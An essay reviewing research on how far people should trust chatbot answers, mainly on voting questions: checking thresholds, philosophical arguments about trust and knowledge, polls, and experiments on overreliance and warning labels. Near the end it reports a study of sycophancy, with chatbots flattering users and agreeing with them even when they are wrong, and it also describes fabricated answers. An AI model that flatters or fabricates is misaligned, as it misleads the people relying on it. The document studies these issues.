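Suppose Ann and Ben receive the same 100 answers, of which 86 are right. Ann gives every answer an 86% chance of being right. Ben gives 80 of them a 95% chance and the other 20 a 50% chance, and 76 of the 80 and 10 of the 20 turn out to be correct. Both people are perfectly calibrated. If each has time to check 20 answers, and a check always finds the error, Ben can check his doubtful 20 and catch 10 of the 14 errors. Ann has no reason to pick one answer over another, so she can expect to catch about 3.

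The difference also affects how much time they lose. Suppose that acting on any of the 14 errors would waste an hour, and that a check takes five minutes and catches 90% of errors. Ann's threshold is about 40 minutes, so she should check all 100 answers. Checking takes her 500 minutes, and she loses another 84, on average, to errors she misses. Ben's threshold is about 11 minutes for the doubtful answers and 111 for the rest, so he checks only the 20 doubtful ones. That takes him 100 minutes, and he loses about 300 to errors he doesn't catch. His total is about three hours less than Ann's, although both have the same average trust in the same system.

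*Calibrated trust* is thus a weaker achievement than it sounds. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes a similar point using the philosopher Edward Craig's account of the good informant, who must be competent and also show a detectable sign by which others can judge whether to rely on her. A chatbot that is right 86% of the time but gives no sign of which answers are doubtful leaves everyone in Ann's position.

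Magnus doubts that an ordinary user could become more like Ben. He argues that chatbots undermine the methods people usually use to judge claims they find online. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language of a subject along with its content, but a language model can produce the language without that knowledge. Readers can still reject an absurd answer, but they can't accept one merely because it sounds plausible, since a chatbot may present a guess in the same way as a fact.

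Testing a chatbot on familiar topics can also mislead. In 2023, Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and got a fairly good answer. He then asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea whose name appears in only a handful of papers. The answers were often terrible, and one traced the name to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. It would be a coincidence if a human expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the questioner's did, but this is rather likely with a chatbot, because the obscure facts that people don't know are also thinly covered in its training data.

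Still, Magnus looks mainly for signs in the answer or its source, while Ben could look at the question. An ordinary user could sort her questions in the same way, using the conditions associated with more errors in the audits, such as a recently changed rule. Like Ben, she won't know which of the doubtful answers are wrong.

### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

Researchers need two numbers to find out whether a warning or a label makes people more like Ben. The *overreliance rate* is the share of incorrect answers that people accept, and the *underreliance rate* is the share of correct answers that they reject. The following example uses 1,000 answers, 860 of them correct, and invented results for three groups of users.

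| | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Underreliance rate | Overreliance rate | Answers handled properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 774 of 860 | 126 of 140 | 10% | 90% | 788 |
| Notice that makes users warier of every answer | 602 of 860 | 98 of 140 | 30% | 70% | 644 |
| Signal that helps users pick out errors | 731 of 860 | 63 of 140 | 15% | 45% | 808 |

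The notice lowers users' acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers from 90% to 70%, so they are no better at telling the two apart. They avoid 28 errors but also reject 172 correct answers they would otherwise have accepted. In a study that measured only overreliance, the notice would look like a success, because overreliance falls by 20 percentage points. With the signal, users accept correct answers at a rate 40 percentage points higher than incorrect ones, which is evidence that they are better at telling the two apart.

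The notice may still be useful, depending on what people do after they reject an answer. If they spend five minutes on the official website, the 200 extra rejections take 1,000 minutes and the checks catch about 25 errors. That is worthwhile when avoiding an error is worth more than about 40 minutes, the same threshold as Ann's. If they give up instead, the 172 discarded answers are a pure loss, and some of those people may not vote. A study of warnings should therefore record what people do after a rejection as well as how many rejections there are.

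### Pritchard's argument

So far, a high enough chance of being right has been sufficient reason to act on an answer when the stakes are low. The philosopher Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is mostly right, yet he argues that nobody should trust it and that trusting it doesn't give people knowledge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trusting a source involves relying on it.
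2. Relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome is *safe*, which means that it could not easily fail to happen.
3. A source can be right nearly all the time and still be unsafe.
4. A person knows something only if she formed her belief in a way that could not easily have made it false.
5. Generative AI could easily give false answers, even though most of its answers are true.

He concludes from premises 1, 2 and 5 that generative AI is untrustworthy, and from premises 4 and 5 that someone who believes an answer only because it came from generative AI doesn't know it, even if the answer is true.

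Pritchard's main illustration of premise 3 is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. In *AI and Bullshit* (2026), Pritchard adds an alarm clock that works 99% of the time and otherwise fails for no apparent reason. Nobody should rely on it to wake them for an important interview.

The parachute example doesn't isolate the role of safety. Anyone would refuse a parachute that fails once in a hundred jumps, whatever the cause, because a 1% chance of death is far too high, and the checking rule explains that refusal without any idea of safety. A better test would compare two models with the same failure rate, one with a weak part that could give way on any jump, and one where the factory packed one parachute in a hundred wrongly and the rest are sound. A skydiver with a sound parachute of the second model is safe in Pritchard's sense,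 but if she can't inspect it, her odds are no better than with the first.

Pritchard's lottery example is stronger. Someone who believes her ticket has lost, only because the odds of winning are so low, is almost certainly right. Yet most people would say she doesn't know it until she reads the result in a respected newspaper, even though newspapers occasionally make misprints. If they are right, knowledge takes more than a high probability. Pritchard thinks it also takes safety. Her belief based on the odds is unsafe because only a few balls had to fall differently for it to be false, whereas the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. He adds that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket because of the odds alone. That is weaker evidence, since people might be angry about losing even a tiny chance of a fortune.

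The argument depends mainly on premise 5. Pritchard takes fabrications as a sign of what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference." He argues that generative AI is neither trying to be accurate, like an expert who makes a mistake, nor trying to be inaccurate, like a liar. His evidence is that it usually withdraws a false answer as soon as a user challenges it. He also points to image systems that describe one picture correctly and fail completely on another that looks identical to people. The withdrawals are fairly weak evidence, because a model whose training rewarded agreement might back down whether its answer was false or true.

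How the errors are distributed is a better test of premise 5. If any answer could just as easily have been false, chatbots are like the parachute with the weak part. If the errors cluster in certain kinds of question, chatbots are more like the badly packed batch, and their answers to other questions may be safe to trust. The theory of once-seen facts predicts clustering, and the audits found some. The argument therefore looks strong for questions about a township's new polling place and much weaker for questions about the date of a presidential election. Pritchard could reply that chatbots also give false answers to questions where nobody expects them, so nobody can be confident about which questions are safe. The Missouri Senate race that ChatGPT made up gives him some support.

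Philosophers haven't settled which errors should count against a belief. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, explains why safety theorists look beyond the single belief in question. A truth of arithmetic could never have been false, but someone who guesses it still doesn't know it, so the test must include other things she could have come to believe. Zhao argues that the existing proposals for which propositions to include fail on a case of lucky belief and on a case of knowledge. Hardly any chatbot answer is safe if a fabricated birthday counts against an answer about Election Day, but a great many are if only repeated answers to the same question count.

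*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) suggests a way to make the issue more empirical. People have long corrected one another's testimony, and a model's text can draw support from that history only if the corrections survive training. The paper predicts that general features of a practice survive better than particulars such as the source or the exact wording. A model should then be better at reproducing how an election notice usually reads than at recalling which county issued which date. This favours Pritchard on the kind of detail voters ask about.

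### The reliabilist replies

Many philosophers would resist premise 4, or say that it requires more than people need. In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker calls reliabilism the dominant theory in contemporary analytic epistemology and credits Alvin Goldman's work for this. In the theory's simplest form, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know why the process works. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) applies the idea to algorithms under the name *computational reliabilism*. A voter who can't inspect how a chatbot works could still be justified in believing it if it is reliable.

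Rare but serious errors are a problem for this view. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses an objection by Paul Humphreys. If a face-recognition system with an excellent record places one innocent person at a crime scene, its average accuracy hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks the error may be grave enough for people to stop regarding the system as reliable.

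Durán separates random errors from systematic ones and proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is probably systematic. A one-off error is bad luck, and people can keep their opinion of the system. For a systematic error, he looks for a gap in people's reasons for judging the system reliable. NarxCare, an American tool that estimates patients' risk of misusing opioids, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody assessing its reliability had considered that possibility. By the same reasoning, a good record on election dates doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable about rules that courts changed last year.

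The re-run test works less well for fabrication than for outdated answers such as the Arizona deadline, which a model that has learned the old rule is likely to repeat. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for the same researcher's birthday, the test wouldn't have flagged any of them because none recurred, even though the guessing behind them was systematic.

Durán allows many grounds for calling a system reliable, from technical testing to open debate among experts. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few," in which the few available indicators have too much influence. A voter often has only one indicator, the headline figure from an audit.

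Reliabilists must also say which process they mean, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. "ChatGPT" is too broad a process to have one error rate, while "ChatGPT in English on the date of a general election" is narrower and has a good record. Pritchard has to decide which errors make an answer unsafe, just as reliabilists have to decide which successes make it reliable. They disagree about knowledge, but both, like Ben, must first sort the answer into the right class.

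In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2025) accepts that language models come close to providing reliabilist justification, but argues that reflective knowledge requires a person to grasp why a claim is true. Understanding why matters little for a registration deadline, which is set by law, but it matters more when a citizen asks whether a rent cap would reduce homelessness, because she may have to defend her view to someone who disagrees.

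Reliabilism and the checking rule both plausibly explain why acting on an unchecked answer can be reasonable, and neither has to show that Pritchard is wrong about knowledge. Someone can sensibly bring an umbrella without knowing that it will rain, and a voter can likewise act on a probable answer when little is at stake. But if Pritchard is right, she shouldn't tell her cousin that she knows the answer.

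### Answers with sources attached

Pritchard criticizes belief that rests on generative AI alone. People can still gain knowledge with its help if they check its output or have independent support for it.

That concession matters more now that chatbots search the web. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) objects that training doesn't preserve access to a model's sources, so users have to verify its claims themselves. It recommends "hopeful skepticism" instead of trust. A chatbot that links to the county's page partly solves this problem. If the voter opens the page and reads the deadline there, she is relying on the county, much as the lottery player relies on the newspaper.

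Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should bother with a chatbot. One answer is that a chatbot can link to the source, and finding a page often takes longer than reading it. If a link cuts the time for a check from five minutes to one, the threshold for checking at an error rate of 5.9% falls from 94 minutes to about 19. Good links therefore make many more answers worth checking, whereas a lower error rate makes fewer worth checking.

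If she doesn't open the link, her belief still rests on the system, which now includes a search. That belief could be safe by Pritchard's standard, but only if the model reliably picks a good page and reports it faithfully, for example by copying an official page accurately every time. The website that misled ChatGPT about Burke County shows that a model can pick a bad page. A link is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than the page itself.

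### Relying without trusting

Some philosophers think the question of how far to trust a chatbot rests on a mistake. People can trust machines if trust only means expecting their answers to be dependable, but most philosophers of trust think it requires more. Durán and Pozzi, who survey the debate, define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor," such as goodwill or commitment. This factor is why a person who reveals a friend's secret betrays her, while a car that won't start only disappoints its driver.

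Durán and Pozzi describe several arguments that machines can't meet this standard. Ryan argues that AI has no goodwill and can't take on commitments, and that an account of trust without either is an account of reliance. Hatherley distinguishes relying on people, which means predicting what they will do, from trusting them, which means judging what they ought to do. Bryson worries, more practically, that companies will use talk of trustworthy AI to shift blame from themselves to their products.

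Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that generative AI has no beliefs. A trustworthy informant must at least present what she believes to be true, and he argues that AI can't believe anything because it doesn't understand its own output. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree with him about whether AI understands. He also argues that AI isn't, strictly speaking, a bullshitter, because a bullshitter talks without caring about the truth but has other motives, and AI has no motives.

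Pritchard uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because it is her job, though she doesn't believe it. He thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but he agrees that they can and should rely on what she teaches them. If he is right, a chatbot's lack of belief in what it says is no reason by itself to reject its answers.

Philosophers also disagree about whether such answers count as testimony. Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can testify. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, rejects both testimony and instrument readings as models for these beliefs and proposes a separate category of technology-based belief. Even among humans, it isn't settled whether a speaker must know what she passes on or need only be a reliable source.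 *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony* raises problems for Fricker's view that she must know it.

The defenders of trust in AI whom Durán and Pozzi discuss mostly weaken the extra factor or move it elsewhere. Starke and colleagues credit AI with minimal agency, comparing it to a Berlin key, which its owner can't remove from the lock without locking the door. But the comparison implies that a key can betray its owner, which hardly anyone would say. Ferrario and colleagues define simple trust as relying on a system without continuing to monitor it. Durán and Pozzi wonder whether that is anything more than reliance. It may not be, but it is the attitude that the checking rule governs. On this definition, a voter may trust a chatbot only with questions below her threshold.

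Nickel argues that a doctor who gives an AI system some authority over a decision can expect it to work as it should, but that its developers are the ones obliged to make it do so. Sutrop holds that people can trust only the developers, not the system. Either view fits civic chatbots better than the idea that software has goodwill. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's error can't sensibly feel betrayed by the chatbot, but she may have a fair complaint against the company that invited her to use it.

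## How people judge and check AI answers

Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot about a voting deadline has first read an audit of the chatbot. People start with a general opinion of AI and then judge the answer by how it reads. Their opinions and judgements seem inconsistent, since most Americans tell pollsters they have little trust in AI, but people in experiments often accept its wrong answers.

### What polls about trust measure

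AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 US adults in July and August. Chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government. Seven percent of people trusted them a great deal or quite a bit, while 71% trusted them only a little or not at all. Separately, 15% had high trust in AI-powered search results to report the outcome of the midterm elections accurately, compared with 34% for official certifications.

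Other polls found more trust, partly because they asked about different things. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a November 2025 poll in which 5% of US adults had a lot of trust in information from AI and another 45% had some. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March how often people could trust such information, 21% chose most or almost all of the time, 49% some of the time and 27% hardly ever. YouGov (2026) asked in February about trust in AI itself, and 58% had little or none. That question may have had little to do with chatbots' answers. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report asking 5,119 US adults, also in February, what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and roughly one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*.

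Quinnipiac's question comes closest to asking people to estimate reliability. Taken literally, the answer "hardly ever" is much too low for routine voting questions in English, since most chatbot answers passed even ISD's demanding audit. Some people therefore probably trust chatbots too little on such questions, although some respondents may have been thinking of fake videos or medical advice.

Much of the distrust comes from people who don't use chatbots. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users in an international survey trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of people overall. In NORC's poll, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never did.

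People may rely on AI even when they have little trust in it. AP-NORC found that 11% of adults got information about the government from a chatbot at least daily, more than the 7% who trusted chatbots highly. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten adults read AI summaries in search results. When AP-NORC asked where people first go to check news about the midterms, 4% named a chatbot and 37% named an internet search, where an AI summary may well be the first thing they see.

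None of these polls showed respondents an AI answer. To learn how people judge such answers, researchers have to show them some and know which ones are wrong.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that each of a model's answers was right. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. Some saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

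The researchers also extracted each model's confidence, which participants couldn't see. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true." They could then compare how well people's judgments and the models' confidence predicted whether the models' answers were right.

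Their first measure is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is one of $M$ groups of answers with similar confidence ratings, $N$ is the total number of answers, conf is a group's average confidence and acc is the share of its answers that were right. If people's average confidence in a group is 90% but 60% of its answers are right, the group's error is 30 percentage points. The formula averages these errors across the groups, weighted by size. People's error was much larger than the models', a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the *calibration gap*. On the exam questions, the gap arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

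The size of that overestimate depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions. They picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who based their expectations on easier, everyday questions would have looked overconfident even if those expectations were sensible.

The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The difference is called the *discrimination gap*. In the earlier example of 100 chatbot answers, Ann, who gives every answer the same chance of being right,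 would score 0.5, and Ben, who can pick out a doubtful group, would score about 0.8 (counting ties as half). The participants scored much closer to Ann, although the models' internal confidence could have helped them score more like Ben.

Participants' own knowledge didn't help much. On the multiple-choice questions, their final answer matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. These models are now several generations old. Newer ones make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may well be harder to spot.

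### Length, explanations and friendliness

People are more confident in an AI's answer when it comes with a longer explanation. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how much the model wrote. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase about how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without any.

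Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effects of explanations and source links separately. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta that was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real, relevant pages, some with both and some with neither. Participants then gave their own answer, which showed whether they had accepted Theta's.

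| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted incorrect answers more often than correct ones. This happened because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the wrong answer was often more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers. Sources without explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of incorrect ones by 10.

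Sources alone also led to the most correct final answers, an average of 52.6%, compared with 51.5% when an explanation was added. But this result depends on Theta being wrong half the time. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate system, adding the explanation would produce more correct final answers once the system was right more than about 57% of the time. Most chatbots in the audits of English-language civic questions are right more often than that. Explanations could therefore leave voters better informed overall, even if they increase overreliance, because voters would reject fewer correct answers.

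Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, it said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of incorrect answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Contradictions seem to help people reject incorrect answers, but only three questions had them, and those questions may have differed in other ways.

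A chatbot's tone can also affect whether people accept its errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. About half got a neutral chatbot, and the rest got a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm style roughly doubled the odds of people agreeing with a wrong answer.

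Yazan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong, because warmth had no statistically significant effect on agreement with correct answers. But the estimated effects on agreement with wrong and correct answers are almost the same size, and the second only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. A simpler interpretation is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth also had no clear effect on how often people ended up with the right answer, so the evidence that it leads them into error is still fairly weak.

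### Who checks

Participants in that experiment could search the web freely. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. They earned ten pence for each question. They still relied too much on the chatbot, which suggests that web access alone is not enough to fix overreliance.

Most people checked either every answer or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites (those without AI-generated answers) for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People with more general trust in chatbots were much less likely to check, and this trust was the best predictor of checking of the factors the researchers measured.

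Trust made people more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. With a chatbot that was right more than half the time, the trusting participants might well have been more accurate overall than the others. Suspicion didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones either. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether it was right or wrong. They rated the difficulty after answering, though, so some may have called a question hard because they had already rejected the chatbot's answer.

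People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites weren't more accurate. This may be because Yazan and colleagues took each wrong answer from the most common misleading results in web searches. For example, a participant who looked for the country with the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America could find respectable pages that supported the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

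Kim and colleagues found that checking was associated with better answers when the links were good. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to check, so the links may not account for the whole difference. Those who opened a relevant page still answered incorrectly nearly two-thirds of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

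None of these experiments tested questions about registering to vote or claiming a benefit. The closest question came from a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, where some of the 16 participants had to find out whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. Yazan and colleagues review an earlier medical experiment in which people with access to both AI and the web were less accurate than people without the AI. They also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news, which is closer to politics. Searching online made people in those experiments 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

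The findings on how well people tell right answers from wrong ones probably apply to civic questions, since a false deadline reads much like a false trivia answer. The findings on checking are harder to apply. A voter can usually confirm a deadline on one official website, so her checks, if she makes them, should work better than those in Yazan's experiment. But a disputed claim about a candidate may have no such page, and people tend to favour search results that fit what they already believe.

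### Reported caution and actual checking

People say they are more selective than these results suggest. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. About two-thirds of the users had come across fabrications. Asked how these had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small drop and 31% a large one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that fabrications lead people to adjust their trust to the situation instead of abandoning it. One participant said they trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would be harmless, but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct.

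A quarter of participants decided whether to check based on the consequences an error could have for them, which roughly follows the checking rule. Another 38% claimed to check everything, which is hard to believe. Some of the same people admitted that they accepted ChatGPT's summaries without question, and Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

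Other self-reports may also overstate how often people check sources. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which is roughly four in ten of those users. But participants in Kim's main experiment opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and in Yazan's study, links from the chatbot accounted for just 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. Being watched may also make people more careful. In Kim's preliminary study, participants who had to think aloud in front of a researcher opened sources 63.8% of the time.

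Yazan and colleagues have evidence of both what participants said about checking and what they did. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. Yet only 54 participants visited ordinary websites for some questions and not others. At least 61 of those 115 must therefore have visited such sites for every question or for none, though some may have been selective about consulting other AI tools.

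This doesn't refute what Ryser's participants reported, because every question in Yazan's experiment was worth the same ten pence, so the stakes gave nobody a reason to check one more carefully than another. People may well check a university essay more thoroughly than a recipe and still follow a fixed habit within each kind of task. If so, how carefully they check answers to civic questions would depend largely on which kind of task they think they are doing. Ryser's participants often checked answers for work or study but often skipped checks on simple facts and general knowledge. A voter registration deadline looks like a simple fact, so people may not check it, even though a wrong date could keep them from voting.

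Some people may also skip checking an answer because they expect it to be difficult. Only 20% of Americans in AP-NORC's poll thought it was easy to verify AI-generated information.

### Errors that nobody discovers

Practice won't necessarily improve people's judgement, because they miss most of the errors they don't check for. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 14% of users weren't sure whether they had ever come across a fabrication. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Another 18% were sure they had never come across one, but they could also have missed some.

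The effect on a user's impression can be large. Let *e* be the chatbot's true error rate, *s* the share of answers that she checks and *d* the chance that a check catches an error. If she discovers errors only by checking, the error rate she sees is

$$e \times s \times d$$

Suppose 14% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and a citizen checks one in five at random, catching nine in ten of the errors in the answers she checks. She will find about 2.5 errors in every 100 answers, so the chatbot will seem to be right more than 97% of the time when it is right only 86% of the time. If she bases her trust on the errors she has found, which is natural, it will be much too high.

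She could correct for this by counting only the answers she checked. She would then find about 2.5 errors in 20, or 12.6%, which is close to the true rate. Few people keep such a tally, and it works only if she picks the answers to check at random. If she checks only those that look suspicious, she may find an error rate higher than the chatbot's overall rate.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from the errors they notice. Among Ryser's participants who had encountered fabrications, 58% recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Someone who has caught several clumsy errors may come to think that errors are usually clumsy, and so trust a fluent answer more, even when it contains a false date.

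Yazan's experiment fits this account, though six questions are a short test. The chatbot was wrong half the time, but participants didn't become clearly less likely to agree with it as they went on. Whether its first answer was right made no clear difference either. The researchers hadn't told participants about the planted errors, so anyone who didn't find one had no reason to become more careful.

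Distrust can last for a similar reason. Someone who rejects a correct answer without checking it never learns that it was right, and someone who avoids chatbots sees hardly any of their answers. In NORC's poll, 43% of people who never used AI in their personal lives had no trust at all in its information. Gottfried and colleagues found that most people who don't use chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason, and that about seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

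Daily users may trust AI more because familiarity builds confidence, as NORC suggests. But people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and heavy users don't discover every error, so AI looks more accurate to them than it is. A poll taken at one point in time can't separate these explanations. If undiscovered errors account for much of the pattern, daily users' high trust is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears.

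Some of Ryser's participants learned about fabrications from an example in the questionnaire. One wrote that it now made "every answer AI has ever given me" feel insecure. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarize a lot of texts, wondered about giving it up. The example may have changed their trust more than months of use had, but it gave them no way to tell which earlier answers were wrong.

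## What warnings about known flaws change

Ryser's questionnaire unsettled some people just by showing them a fabrication. Companies try something similar when they add a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. A notice costs almost nothing and covers every answer, including those on subjects nobody has audited. But users still have to find the mistakes themselves, and most experiments suggest that a notice does little to help them.

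### From doubt to decision

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI to get something done. In its account, a warning leads to a better decision only if a person first doubts an answer, then checks it, and then changes what she does.

A voter may accept that chatbots make mistakes without doubting the registration deadline one gives her. If she does doubt it, she may not have time to look it up, or she may find last year's page. She can also disregard the date without checking it, which keeps her from relying on a wrong date but means she loses useful information if the date is right.

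The losses at each step multiply. Suppose 20% of people who receive a false deadline doubt it, half of the doubters check, and nine in ten of those who check find the error. Then 9% of the recipients discover the mistake. A warning that doubled the number of doubters would raise that share to 18%. If only one doubter in ten checked, the same warning would raise the share from 1.8% to 3.6%. A survey about trust would make the warning look equally successful in both cases.

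Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies measured reliance, while few measured doubt or checking directly, so when a warning doesn't work, researchers often can't tell which step failed. General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. One likely reason is that people in the middle of a task seldom ask whether something is true unless prompted, and a warning that looks the same beside every answer probably does little to prompt them.

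### The standard notice

ChatGPT's notice has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three written cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for a different diagnosis. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

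The title slightly overstates the result. The margin of error is wide enough that the notice could have halved or doubled the odds of a student changing her mind. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in similar experiments, so they had little trust to lose. Ordinary users may have more, since most people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues usually went along with the model.

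The trial also can't show whether the notice helped students recognize bad advice, because the researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, the notice made some students think harder without changing what they decided.

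### Less trust, similar influence

A longer warning can lower people's trust and still leave them believing a particular falsehood. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had 603 US adults read an article. Most read a one-sided case, written by ChatGPT, for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. A control group read an unrelated article about a radio host. One group saw ChatGPT's standard notice after the trickle-down article, and another read a 174-word passage beforehand explaining that AI systems can absorb human biases and produce false claims.

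Participants then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with claims about trickle-down economics. The passage lowered trust, but the short notice had no detectable effect. Neither made people less likely to agree with the article's claims. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read the passage were warier of AI but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument.

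A second experiment, with 620 people, tested that explanation. The new article contained fake experts and statistics. Some participants then read a 77-word correction, which outlined the main criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence. A longer warning about AI, shown before the article, did not reduce it significantly, but when participants received both, the article had no detectable influence.

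The warning had an estimated effect of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the correction, but the experiment couldn't establish that one worked better than the other. A Tech Policy Press article reviewing other studies reports more hopeful results: brief explanations and reminders about AI errors lower the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Those figures don't show whether true statements also lost credibility.

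A correction, unlike a warning, requires somebody to know already that the answer is false. Fact-checkers can correct an article that thousands of people read, but they won't see the deadline that a chatbot invented for one voter.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied a different flaw, sycophancy, which is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a banner adding that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A fourth group also read that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

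The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two explicit banners made people trust the chatbot less and think it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. These banners didn't significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends.

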